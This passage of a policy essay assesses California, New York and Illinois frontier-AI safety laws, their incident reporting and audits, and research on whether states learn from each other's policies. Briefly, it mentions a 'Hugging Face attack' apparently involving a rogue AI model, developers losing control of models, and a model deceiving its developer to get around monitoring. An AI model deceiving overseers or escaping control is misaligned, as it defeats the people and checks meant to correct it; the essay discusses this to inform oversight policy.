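Near misses are more common than disasters, and other industries learn from them. In aviation, pilots report near collisions, and investigators know fairly well how one can become a crash. Nobody yet knows how often an AI system that escapes a test environment would go on to do serious damage, or whether a rule that prevents small escapes also prevents large ones. A developer could fix every flaw that its current models have exploited and still be unprepared for a more capable model. A drop in near misses would be encouraging,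 but it would not show how much the risk of disaster had fallen.

The three laws are also too similar to test different approaches. New York and Illinois took most of their definitions and duties from California, and mostly the same companies must comply with all three. If any of the laws reduces the risk, it will be very hard to tell which law or clause was responsible.

### Whether reporting and audits produce useful information

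The claim about information is stronger because officials can test it without a disaster or a comparison state that lacks the law. They can check what developers file against what emerges from other sources. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Brookings describes the law similarly.

The first serious test of the reporting requirement went badly. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The public learned the details of the attack from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

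SB 53 counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

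Only the fourth category covers near misses. If someone stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, its developer would not have to report the theft under the first category until somebody was hurt. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators narrowed some of these categories during the bill's passage to cover only events that cause harm. The change may have spared developers some paperwork, but it excluded many of the events a state could learn the most from.

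State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, thinks it was a mistake to replace his original bill with a narrower one, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI also said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

This result is useful because it took less than a year, came from a real event, and is available to any other legislature. But New York had already put the same four categories into its own law, and Illinois had signed its law ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. New York may be able to fix the problem without a new statute, because its law lets the responsible office consider further reporting requirements by regulation. SB 53 gives California's agency no comparable power.

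There is less evidence from enforcement. In February 2026, critics alleged that OpenAI had released a model without following its published framework. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, who said OpenAI seemed to be answering that its criteria were ambiguous. Only the attorney general can bring a case for penalties.

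The dispute points to a weakness in SB 53, which sets no minimum level of safety. The law penalizes a developer for breaking its own promises, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to make fewer promises or word them vaguely. A developer can also weaken its safety framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Other states could learn whether this is happening by comparing successive versions of each framework to see if the commitments become less specific.

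The public can't see most of the filings, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the emergency services office must produce a yearly report on incidents, with names removed and figures combined. With so few large developers, such a report may contain little more than a count. New York's first report is due a year later.

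Sharing incident reports between states is also uncertain. California's law lets officials pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies," which doesn't clearly include agencies in New York. That is narrow for a law meant to produce evidence for others. New York's office can choose to share its reports with other governmental entities.

States could learn more from audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with the Illinois law, and they must publish a redacted version of the result. A state can learn whether these audits find any problems. But it can't measure their effect by comparing Illinois with California, where audits are voluntary, because one audit covers a company that operates in both states.

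For example, suppose two auditors examine the same developer without seeing each other's work. The first finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the faults that the first one found, so a reasonable guess is that its 10 faults are half of the total, which would be about 20. Together the auditors found 16, so about 4 remain. The estimate is too low if some faults are hard for anyone to find, but it is still far more informative than a statement that the company has substantially complied.

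An auditor who checks compliance may also miss flaws in the framework itself, since a developer can fully comply with a poor one. Ziosi and her co-authors say California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Acting as a stopgap

States also have leverage over frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and few large developers would give up New York's customers to avoid its law. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do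 so" (Office of Sen. McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

Neither politician was proposing an experiment, so the laws should be judged by how much protection they give. SB 53 probably adds a modest amount. The legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The law penalizes developers that stop publishing them or ignore them, protects employees who report dangers, and gives officials information about models that a company is still using only internally. That information could matter a great deal, since the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model.

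State laws also do little about a foreign developer that publishes its model weights and has no office or assets in the United States. They may miss smaller models as training becomes more efficient. The California legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation. Such a stopgap is most useful while a few large companies in or near the state have the most dangerous capabilities.

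After the Hugging Face attack, legislators from California, New York and Illinois jointly called on the leading AI companies to set up a safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). This suggests they didn't think their own laws were enough.

### The case for federal authority

To check whether a model's help with a nuclear weapon is accurate, a tester has to know the right answer, which is usually classified. Federal laboratories employ people who know it and can legally discuss it with one another. California's emergency services office mainly deals with disasters such as fires and earthquakes. The office can hire AI specialists (a contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined it), but it can't give them access to federal secrets.

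The federal government also has powers that states lack. It can restrict exports of advanced chips, direct the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and require companies to put defense orders first. The Constitution bars states from making treaties, so only the federal government can negotiate binding limits with China or agree with allies on how to inspect data centers. Congress would also take more of the total harm into account than any one state does.

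A recent discovery shows the value of these advantages. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

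The federal government could act on what the companies told it. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to the newer standards. The United States had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid. A state agency would have struggled to check the mathematics, could not have set national encryption standards, and would have had less standing to brief an ally. Sharing the details with more offices would also have increased the risk of a leak.

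The discovery would not have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53 either, since nobody was hurt and no model is known to have deceived its developer. The companies could have met California's reporting requirements without telling the state anything.

Some decisions about defense also need to be made nationally. Hugging Face reported that restrictions on leading commercial models had hampered its response to the attack, because safeguards against attackers can also block defenders. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* recommends a federal strategy for deciding who gets fuller access to these models and a common standard for security alerts about AI agents. If each state kept its own list of trusted defenders, an attacker could apply in the state with the weakest checks.

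### Replies from the states

These are good reasons for Congress to legislate, but it hasn't passed a comprehensive law. The cryptography disclosure went well partly because two companies chose to share their findings. Another company might keep a similar discovery to itself or tell its customers first. Federal expertise doesn't help much if officials can't compel a developer to cooperate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that existing frameworks largely agree on how to govern frontier models and differ more on what to cover, so Congress would at least have a common starting point.

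Defenders of state laws can also argue that having several regulators protects the country from one regulator's mistake. Suppose three state agencies each have a 30 percent chance of overlooking a warning sign. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. If they all depend on the same report from the developer, that chance could be close to 30 percent.

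California and New York are closer to the second case, because they use the same four categories of incident. A repeat of the Hugging Face attack might not have to be reported in either state. Illinois's audits add a real second check, and New York could add another by regulation. To guard against a shared mistake, states need different sources of information, which they won't get by copying one another's statutes. A federal agency with its own testing staff would add another source, as long as it didn't replace the others.

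State liability law also generally lets people injured by a careless company sue. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act removes that right, though the RAISE Act gives private citizens no new right to sue over violations. A published safety framework could help a plaintiff show that a developer had recognized a danger and failed to take its own precautions.

Lawsuits deter moderate harms much better than catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with assets of $20 billion faces a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, and could remove that chance for $1 billion. The precaution is worth $5 billion to the public. The developer's expected loss is only $200 million, because a judgment would bankrupt it before it had paid the full damages. If liability is its only concern, it won't take the precaution. A state could require developers to carry insurance,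 but few insurers would cover a loss of that size, and none could pay for a severe pandemic. Some government has to require the precaution before the harm occurs if the developer is to spend the $1 billion.

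## Whether states copy what works

States had been copying California's breach notification law for years when, in 2011, researchers published a favorable estimate of what such laws achieve. The early adopters can't have relied on that evidence, though they may have chosen well.

Learning from another state takes three steps. Somebody has to produce a result, officials elsewhere have to see it, and it has to change what they do, either by persuading them to pass a law or by dissuading them. Even a well-designed trial won't teach other states anything if their officials don't read the evaluation or have already decided how to vote. If each step happened half the time, independently of the others, only one law in eight would teach another state anything.

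### Why copying a neighbor doesn't prove learning

Suppose Iowa restricts insurers' software and Nebraska passes a similar law two years later. Nebraska's legislators may have studied Iowa's figures on denied claims, or they may have used the same lobbyist's draft or responded to voters as angry as Iowa's. They may also have imitated Iowa because they see it as similar to their own state, or because they feared losing something to it. That kind of fear led some states to start lotteries when their residents were driving across the border to buy tickets.

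A map of which states have the law would look the same in every case. Political parties add to the confusion. Governments run by the same party answer to similar voters, so they may try the same policy at about the same time without looking at one another. *How Do Public Officials Learn About Policy?* points out that observers can't tell this apart from learning by watching who adopts what. Even where politicians do learn more from their neighbors, it "remains unclear" why, according to Cruz and Pereira (2025), in *Why are Politicians More Likely to Learn From Neighbors?*

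To detect learning, researchers need to know how the first state's law turned out. Suppose half of all first trials go well and half go badly, and consider two imaginary countries:

| Result in the first state | Chance that a neighbor adopts, if states merely copy | Chance that a neighbor adopts, if states learn |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 35% |
| Bad | 20% | 5% |
| Average | 20% | 20% |

A researcher who records only adoptions finds a rate of 20 percent in both countries. She can see the difference only if she separates the good results from the bad ones, which few studies of state policy have been able to do.

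### Children's health insurance and welfare

Congress created the Children's Health Insurance Program in 1997 for children whose families earned too much for Medicaid but had trouble affording private insurance. States had a lot of freedom in designing their programs. The goal of reducing the number of uninsured children was easy to state and measure.

Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, studied the changes states made to these programs from 1998 to 2001. For each year, he paired every state with every other, treating one as a possible learner and the other as a possible teacher. Fifty states make 2,450 such pairs, because either state can be the learner. He asked whether the learner changed its program to look more like the teacher's, and whether this was more likely if the teacher's program had succeeded.

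States were more likely to imitate those with successful policies than those with failing ones. Evidence of success mattered most for changes that cut a program's costs, and for changes made by legislatures rather than agencies. A legislature that wants to spend less on sick children has good reason to check first that another state did so without serious harm. States also imitated others with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just their neighbors.

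Designs like this can make a shared trend look like copying. If every state is moving toward the same kind of program, the slower states will seem to be copying the faster ones. If the faster ones also insure more children, the slower ones will seem to be copying success. Still, Volden compared successes with failures, which is impossible with an ordinary map of adoptions.

Volden later looked at whether states drop policies that have failed elsewhere. After the 1996 welfare reform, states tried many ways of moving people from welfare into work. *Failures* (Volden 2016) examined pairs of states that both had a given policy between 1997 and 2002. If the policy failed in one state, the other was much more likely to abandon it. Volden judged failure by whether welfare recipients found jobs and whether the number of people on welfare and the poverty rate fell.

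This is in some ways better evidence of learning than the insurance study. Fashion can explain why states adopt a policy, but it doesn't easily explain why they drop it after another state's poor results. The main rival explanation is that both states had the same bad luck. For example, if a factory town in each state lost its employer, the policy might fail in both, and each might drop it without noticing the other's results.

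States learned more from others with a similar ideology, and conservative states did not drop policies at a significant rate after those policies failed in liberal states, according to the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*. Professional legislatures, where members earned almost $100,000 a year, learned more than citizen legislatures, where they earned less than $10,000. Volden told his university that states learn from failures "only if they have highly professional state legislatures," but in his article he made the weaker claim that such learning is more common there. Both versions weaken the argument for states as laboratories, because few states pay their legislators close to $100,000.

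### Handing officials the results

Neither of Volden's studies shows whether an official had seen the other state's results. An experiment can settle this by giving the results to some officials and not others.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, did this with Brazilian mayors, who have considerable power over local policy. At a convention in 2016, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research about reminder letters to taxpayers. Earlier trials had found that the letters increased tax compliance. In Peru, a simple reminder had raised it by 10 percent, and a reminder that also mentioned that most people pay on time had raised it by 20 percent.

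About 38 percent of the invited mayors came. The researchers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they were sending reminders. Among municipalities that received no invitation, 31.7 percent were. Attending the session raised the chance of sending reminders by 10.3 percentage points. Since most invited mayors stayed away, the gain across everyone invited was only about 4 points. The estimate is imprecise, at 1.9 standard errors from zero, but it is one of the few direct demonstrations that telling politicians about research changes what their governments do.

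Mayors who couldn't run again were about as likely to adopt the letters as those who could, so re-election doesn't seem to have been the main motive. The mayors might have responded just as well to a recommendation with no research behind it. The letters were cheap, easy to send and politically harmless, and the mayors trusted the organization that ran the convention. An AI law that a large industry opposes has none of these advantages.

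In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials the results of studies on early childhood programs. The officials were willing to pay about $36 on average to see a study, out of a budget the researchers gave them. Most changed their beliefs after seeing one, though about a quarter did not. The researchers found little sign that officials dismissed findings they disliked.

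The officials were worse at judging how much weight to give a study. A study from Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one from Jamaica. Under standard statistical assumptions, officials should have given it about 11 times as much weight relative to their prior beliefs, but they gave it 1.8 times as much. Legislators who make the same mistake will give too much weight to results from small states, where a few more or fewer incidents can make a law look like a success or a failure.

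Hjort and colleagues ask why officials who value research this much don't already have it, but leave the question open. This may be partly because officials watch a few places instead of searching for the best evidence. In *City Learning*, a survey of US mayors, some looked beyond nearby and similar cities to "high capacity" ones they respected. If state legislators do the same, they could consider a mediocre result from California but miss a good one from an obscure state.

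### When a government ignores its own trial

A government may not use the results of a trial, even one it paid for. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 randomized trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that helps governments test small changes to letters and emails. One trial compared the usual letter about unpaid traffic fines with a simpler version. City staff helped design each trial, dealt with legal and political obstacles beforehand, and received a short report on the results.

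The cities adopted the new design in only 27 percent of cases, and the results made little difference:

| Trials | Share in which the city adopted the new design |
|---|---|
| The design helped, by a statistically significant margin | 30% |
| It seemed to help, but not by a significant margin | 25% |
| It seemed to make things worse | 25% |
| The trial changed a letter or email the city already sent | 67% |
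| The trial created a new letter or email | 12% |

Cities adopted designs with larger benefits somewhat more often, but chance could explain the difference. Whether the city already sent the letter mattered far more. A city that did only had to change the wording, while a new letter required finding staff and setting up a routine, which usually didn't happen. The gap in adoption between existing and new communications was 55 percentage points, far more than the 11 expected by academics and behavioral scientists who tried to predict the results.

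Forgetting doesn't seem to explain why cities didn't adopt more of the designs that worked, since city staff who said they remembered the result had it right in 14 of 15 cases. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would have helped them adopt a successful design, stronger evidence ranked near the bottom and attention from senior decision-makers near the top. Adopting every effective design would have improved the cities' target outcomes by 2.7 percentage points on average, but the actual improvement was about 0.9 points.

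Unlike a letter, a statute stays in force until somebody repeals it. Inertia should therefore slow the spread of good laws, but also keep bad ones in place once a state has passed them.

### What predicts which states adopt a policy

*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) is the broadest study of how policies spread between states. It covers 602 state policies in the 48 contiguous states from the 1950s to 2020. Of these, 549 came from an existing database of state laws and 53 from economics papers that studied a state policy's effects. The policies cover twenty subjects, from bicycle helmets to abortion.

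For each state that hadn't yet adopted a policy, they asked whether similar states had. They did this for several kinds of similarity. To measure it for distance, they took the nearest third of the other states, which is 15 of the 47, and compared the number of adopters there with what chance would produce:

*s* = (probability that chance would give fewer adopters) − (probability that it would give more)

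Suppose 16 states have adopted a policy. If they were scattered at random, about five would be among the 15 states nearest a given state. If exactly five are, *s* is 0.01, so nearby states are about as likely as others to have adopted the policy. If ten are, *s* is 0.998, and if none are, it is close to −1.

They calculated the same measure for states with similar populations and economies and for states with a similar Republican share of the presidential vote. For party control, they grouped states by whether Democrats held the governorship and both chambers, Republicans held all three, or control was divided.

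They then estimated the chance, *P*, that a state would adopt a given policy in a given year:

log[*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)] = *a* + *b* + β₁*s*₁ + β₂*s*₂ + β₃*s*₃ + β₄*s*₄

Here *a* is the policy's general popularity in that decade, *b* covers the state's own features, such as its income, and each β measures how strongly adoption by one group of similar states predicts adoption by this state. The βs are comparable because every *s* ranges from −1 to 1.

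| Similarity in | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population and economy | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Distance | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Presidential vote | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Party control, for states under one party | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

In the 2010s, a typical state had about a 5 percent chance of adopting a given policy each year. The coefficient for party control is 0.64, so that chance rises to about 9 percent when *s* for party control goes from 0 to 1. The same change in *s* for distance raises it to about 7.4 percent. In the 1980s, the typical chance was 3 percent, and the same change in *s* for the presidential vote raised it only to 3.2 percent.

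The rise in the two political measures is clear. It is less certain that they matter more than distance, because the gap between 0.64 and 0.42 is only about 1.6 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. Neighbors still matter, and the estimate for distance was higher in the 2010s than in any earlier decade. Party control also doesn't help predict which states divided governments will follow, because they don't follow other divided governments.

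DellaVigna and Kim simulated how a policy that starts in California would spread. With the coefficients from the 1990s, it spreads mainly through the West. With those from the 2010s, it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, and Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it. They also found that policies now spread faster, which leaves less time to find out whether the first state's law worked.

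### Whether party has replaced evidence

Voters could be behind the change. If Californians and New Yorkers increasingly want the same laws, their governments will pass them whichever party is in power. DellaVigna and Kim tested this by adding surveys of voters' views and migration between states, for the 33 states with enough data. The coefficient on the presidential vote fell from 0.41 to 0.29, so part of that effect probably came from voters. The coefficient on party control hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.55.

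They also looked at 118 times between 1990 and 2020 when one party took full control of a divided state government. Over the next four years, the state became about 2 percentage points more likely to adopt a policy that leaned the new government's way, compared with one that leaned the other way. That is a large change, since the typical yearly chance of adoption is about 5 percent. The chance of adopting a neutral policy didn't rise, and similar changes of control before 1990 had no partisan effect. This is their best evidence that parties cause the pattern, though an election that changes the government may also reflect a change in what voters want.

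Partisanship can outweigh federal money and local need when states decide whether to adopt a policy, as the expansion of Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act shows. From 2014 the federal government paid the full cost of covering newly eligible people, and later 90 percent. Republican states had more people who stood to benefit, but they were slower to join, and several never did. When the original Medicaid program began in 1966, a state's voting record didn't predict when it would join.

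None of this directly shows whether states ignore results, because DellaVigna and Kim didn't know how well most of the 602 policies had worked. Among the policies taken from economics papers, they could separate those with good effects from those with no, bad or mixed effects. Since 2000, party control has predicted the spread of both groups about equally, with coefficients of 0.59 for effective policies and 0.62 for the rest.

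Those two numbers support only limited conclusions. They come from only 19 effective policies and 18 others. The model also accounts for each policy's overall popularity separately, so the coefficients reflect which states adopt a policy, not how many. If effective policies spread twice as fast as ineffective ones but along the same party lines, the coefficients would look the same. The economists' papers date from 2012 to 2021, so many legislators voted before the evidence on a policy existed.

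DellaVigna and Kim acknowledge other limits. They describe most of their results as patterns, not causes. Their data don't include the text of the laws, how an idea traveled, or repeals, which they say are rare. A state that copied a policy, saw it fail and dropped it therefore looks the same as one that kept it, so the data can't show the kind of learning that Volden's second study examined.

Party ties may even help legislators learn from other states. A Republican legislator in Ohio may trust what a Republican colleague in Indiana tells her about a new law, and may have no contacts in Illinois. She would learn from the results of other states' experiments, but only from half of them.

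### What partisans are willing to hear

The political scientist Jacob Grumbach argues in *Laboratories Against Democracy* (2022) that as Congress became gridlocked, national activists and party groups turned to the states, and Republican and Democratic states began carrying out increasingly different agendas. In *Is democracy declining in the American states?*, a podcast episode about the book, Grossmann says Grumbach found that states copy electorally successful policies only from states controlled by the same party.

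Governors can learn from election results which laws will help keep them in office, but not what those laws did for the people they cover. Electoral success can be a very poor guide to a law's effects when voters can't see them. Job applicants in New York City, for example, could hardly have rewarded or punished anyone for the effects of the hiring law, because nobody knew what those effects were.

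An experiment on local officials gives some reason to think that partisans will still listen. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (2017), Butler, Volden and colleagues described other cities' zoning and home foreclosure policies to officials across the country and asked whether they wanted to learn more. The policies leaned left, and conservative officials were less interested than liberal ones.

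The researchers varied the descriptions at random. Conservatives who read that the policy had succeeded, or that Republicans had adopted it, were as interested as liberals who had read the basic version. Butler and colleagues report that about two-thirds of these conservatives wanted to know more.

This is encouraging, but an official who votes for the other side's policy may lose a primary election, a risk she doesn't take by wanting to know more about it. The researchers could also announce that a policy had succeeded, whereas a real legislator has to decide whether to believe the supporters who call it a success or the opponents who call it a failure. A clear result from an evaluator both sides trust would come closest to the conditions of the experiment. Since the policies all leaned left, the experiment also doesn't show whether liberals would become more open to a conservative policy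 in the same way.

### Who does the experimenting

After the 2016 elections, Republicans took full control of Iowa's government for the first time in nearly two decades. They soon passed a law restricting public sector unions. Much of it came from a proposal by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills. A think tank in a national conservative network published briefs supporting the law, and the Iowa chapter of Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group the Koch brothers founded, pressed legislators to support it. Iowa seems to have largely adopted a national group's policy rather than worked out a solution to a local problem for other states to study.

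*The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* (Tyler and Gerken, 2021) argues that much state policymaking now depends on networks of interest groups, activists and donors. States lack the money and incentives to invent policies, yet they produce many. Tyler and Gerken attribute this mainly to the networks, which design policies, reward the politicians who support them, and carry them to other states. On this view, the networks are the real laboratories, and courts that shield states from federal interference to encourage experiments are protecting the wrong thing.

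The argument weakens the claim that states run fifty independent trials, since states that adopt the same network's bill are mostly testing one idea. It is a weaker objection to the claim that someone learns from those trials. A group that works in thirty states can use a lesson in all of them, so it has less reason than a single state to wait for someone else to run the trial. It may also employ people to read evaluations, which many legislators can't afford to do, and it can remember what happened in 2019 after most of the legislators involved have left.

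How a group responds to an evaluation depends on its goals. Suppose five states require audits of hiring software, and two good evaluations find that the audits did not change who got hired. A civil rights group that wants fairer hiring has a reason to rewrite its model bill, while an association of auditing firms has a reason to keep the bill and find better talking points. An industry group that opposed the law will send both evaluations to legislatures across the country, and will probably leave out a third that found a benefit.

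On Tyler and Gerken's account, then, much of the learning happens outside the state capitols and is less trustworthy. Every group can be expected to find out which bills pass, which survive in court and which win votes. But someone will find out which bills work only if a group cares about the answer, or if rival groups make claims that a legislator can check against each other. Checking takes staff, which may be one reason professional legislatures learned more from failure in Volden's study.

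### Where officials have learned

The cases in which officials did respond to evidence have several features in common:

- People broadly agreed on the aim and could count progress toward it, as with insured children, welfare recipients in work or taxes paid.
- Officials had the means to find and judge the evidence, or somebody brought it to them.
- The evidence came from a government with similar politics or from a source they trusted.
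- Acting on it was cheap, or meant adjusting something the government already did.

No single study establishes all of these, and they probably make states look somewhat better at learning than they are. Researchers can test for learning only where they can measure success, which is also where officials can learn most easily.

Restrictions on insurers' software come closer to meeting these conditions than other AI rules do. Officials in Iowa would still have to trust a result from Washington, a Democratic state, but they could act on it by adjusting a rule they already have.

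## How AI laws have spread between states

Iowa and Washington both restricted health insurers' use of AI in the first half of 2026, before either could know how the other's rule affected denials of care. Most states that pass AI laws also don't know how other states' laws have worked, so if they copy one another, they are probably copying things such as wording or a party's position.

### The first AI laws

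*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) found 181 AI bills in state legislatures from 2018 to August 2022, 27 of which became law. These laws predate ChatGPT, and several only set up committees to study AI or programs to promote it.

The researchers estimated how likely each state was to pass its first AI law in a given year. States were less likely to pass one when unemployment was high, perhaps because legislators didn't want to seem keen on AI while voters were losing jobs. Large economies and full Democratic control seemed to make a law more likely, but the evidence for this was weaker. Having a neighbor with an AI law made no detectable difference.

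That doesn't rule out copying. The model had fifteen explanatory factors and at most 27 laws to explain, so it could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect of neighbors. It also linked high inflation to fewer laws, but it used the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. With so few years of data, almost anything else that changed nationally could have produced the same pattern.

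Party mattered more in individual votes. Parinandi and colleagues examined more than 1,700 votes that legislators cast in 32 final votes on AI bills from 2019 to 2022. Republicans had about an 84 percent chance of supporting a bill that protected consumers, compared with 99.8 percent for Democrats. The parties did not clearly differ on other AI bills, which mostly promoted economic development. By 2022, AI bills divided the parties more than the average bill did.

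For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, though only about 2 percent of those invited took part. Of the respondents, 73 percent thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, with little difference between the parties. But 67 percent of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans.

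Researchers also followed four debates over AI rules that became law. One concerned a 2019 Idaho bill that would have required proof that software for assessing defendants before trial was free of bias. Opponents disputed that bias was a real problem, so the sponsor dropped the requirement. The legislature then unanimously passed a law that only opened the tools to public inspection. One of its main supporters was a trade group for the bail industry, which stood to lose business to the software.

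Illinois moved in the other direction. In 2019, both parties supported a law requiring employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race and ethnicity. In both states, legislators argued mainly about how much a law should demand rather than how well an earlier one had worked.

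### Which states pass AI laws, and whose words they use

*Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026) examines how states deal with the security of AI systems. It compares states in pairs, much as Volden did for children's health insurance, and finds that economic capacity and professional legislatures predicted adoption, while distance did not. This could mean that states learn from each other, since Volden found that professional legislatures learned more from other states' failures. But professional legislatures also have more staff, so they can write more bills without looking at any other state.

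Two analyses from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, examined which states introduce AI bills and which pass them. The first found that younger, wealthier and more Democratic states introduced the most bills. The second, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), tracked 386 bills up to October 20, 2025, and found that bills failed more often in richer and better-educated states. Those states can still end up with more laws. For example, a rich state that introduced 40 bills and passed 10 percent would get four laws, while a poorer state that introduced five and passed 40 percent would get two.

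Bills on how governments manage AI were the most likely to pass, and 44 of the 114 had become law. Only 15.5 percent of bills on transparency and trust had passed, though most of the rest were still active. Bills to protect individuals were the least likely to pass, which limited what states could learn from one another about protecting people.

Denford and colleagues looked for combinations of six features, such as income and the governor's party, that were associated with bills passing or stalling. Even if each feature has only two values, there are 64 possible combinations and only 50 states. They describe some of their explanations as speculation. None of the six features records whether another state had already passed a similar law, so the analysis can't show whether states copied each other.

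*Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a Georgia Tech dissertation by Eunji Emily Kim, compares the text of more than 600 bills from all fifty states, dating from 2017 to 2025. Legislators often reintroduced their own state's bills or filed duplicates in the same session. Bills in different states used similar rhetoric, but legislators reused only limited text from other states' earlier bills. Kim concluded that similar wording often reflects routine or symbolism rather than direct diffusion. Bills were more likely to pass if their sponsors were politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor.

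This is hard to reconcile with the industry complaint that legislators often mimic other states' bills, or with the companion-chatbot laws, most of which build on two originals. But nearly all of those laws date from 2026, after Kim's data ended. Legislators can also copy an idea without copying the words. A state that requires chatbots to remind users every three hours that they aren't human has probably borrowed from New York, even if its law shares no sentences with New York's.

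### Guidance on AI in schools

The most detailed evidence of copying comes from state guidance on AI in schools, not from laws. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compared the latest guidance from 35 state education departments and Puerto Rico, 1,539 pages in all. Guidance is easier to copy than a statute because it isn't binding and no legislature has to vote on it.

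The researchers first checked whether the documents cited other states. Of the 36, 21 did, with 61 citations among them:

| How the document used the other state's work | Citations |
|---|---|
| Footnote or entry in a reference list | 36 |
| Item in a list of resources | 17 |
| Took specific material and acknowledged it | 8 |

Most of the citations went to a few states that had published early, especially Oregon, Washington and North Carolina. But only four states cited California's guidance, even though it came out a month after Oregon's, which was the first. The eight clear cases of borrowing include North Dakota, which built on North Carolina's plan for introducing AI, and Wisconsin, which labeled material as "borrowed from" Washington.

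States relied more on outside groups than on one another. TeachAI, a nonprofit that the computer science education group Code.org helped launch, appears in 28 of the 36 documents. Wyoming used TeachAI's template for school guidance word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it.

Memon and colleagues looked for unacknowledged copying by states and found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases. They also used a language model to score how similar sentences were in meaning, and found 88 nearly identical shared sentences, scoring at least 0.98 out of 1.

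The count of matching ten-word phrases overstates the copying, because the phrases overlap. A copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them, so about 70 such passages would account for the total. Some matches may be quotations from the federal privacy laws that most of the documents cite. The 88 sentences amount to roughly one for every 17 pages. States clearly copied some text but seem to have written most of their documents themselves.

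The documents also drew on quite different sources. Two-thirds of the 328 sources appeared in only one document, and states in the same region were no more likely to share sources than states far apart.

Party also did not explain which topics the guidance covered. States with more Democratic legislators were not significantly more likely to discuss deepfakes or students with disabilities, for example, and all but one of the documents covered privacy and biased algorithms. This differs from what DellaVigna and Kim found for state laws in general, possibly because education officials, not legislators, issue the guidance. The researchers also recorded only whether a document mentioned a topic, so their data would not show any disagreement about what schools should do.

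Memon and colleagues see their results as an example of Tyler and Gerken's argument that outside networks do much of the states' policymaking. If the advice in TeachAI's template is poor, the states that used it will all make the same mistake. Technology companies, which benefit when schools teach with AI, have funded Code.org.

The researchers conclude that states learn from one another. One of them helped write Washington's guidance, which is among the most cited, so he has some stake in that conclusion. A citation shows that an official found another state's document, but not that she knew whether students there learned more or cheated less. The researchers leave the guidance's effects in classrooms to future work.

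None of these studies tested whether states adopted AI laws or guidance after seeing measured results from another state, because none had data on how well earlier policies had worked. Parinandi and colleagues come closest when they discuss driverless cars, which Nevada became the first state to authorize in 2011. They write that other states proposed safety and privacy rules after gathering information on the cars' effects, but they don't examine what that information was or whether it changed anyone's vote.

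### Colorado's AI Act

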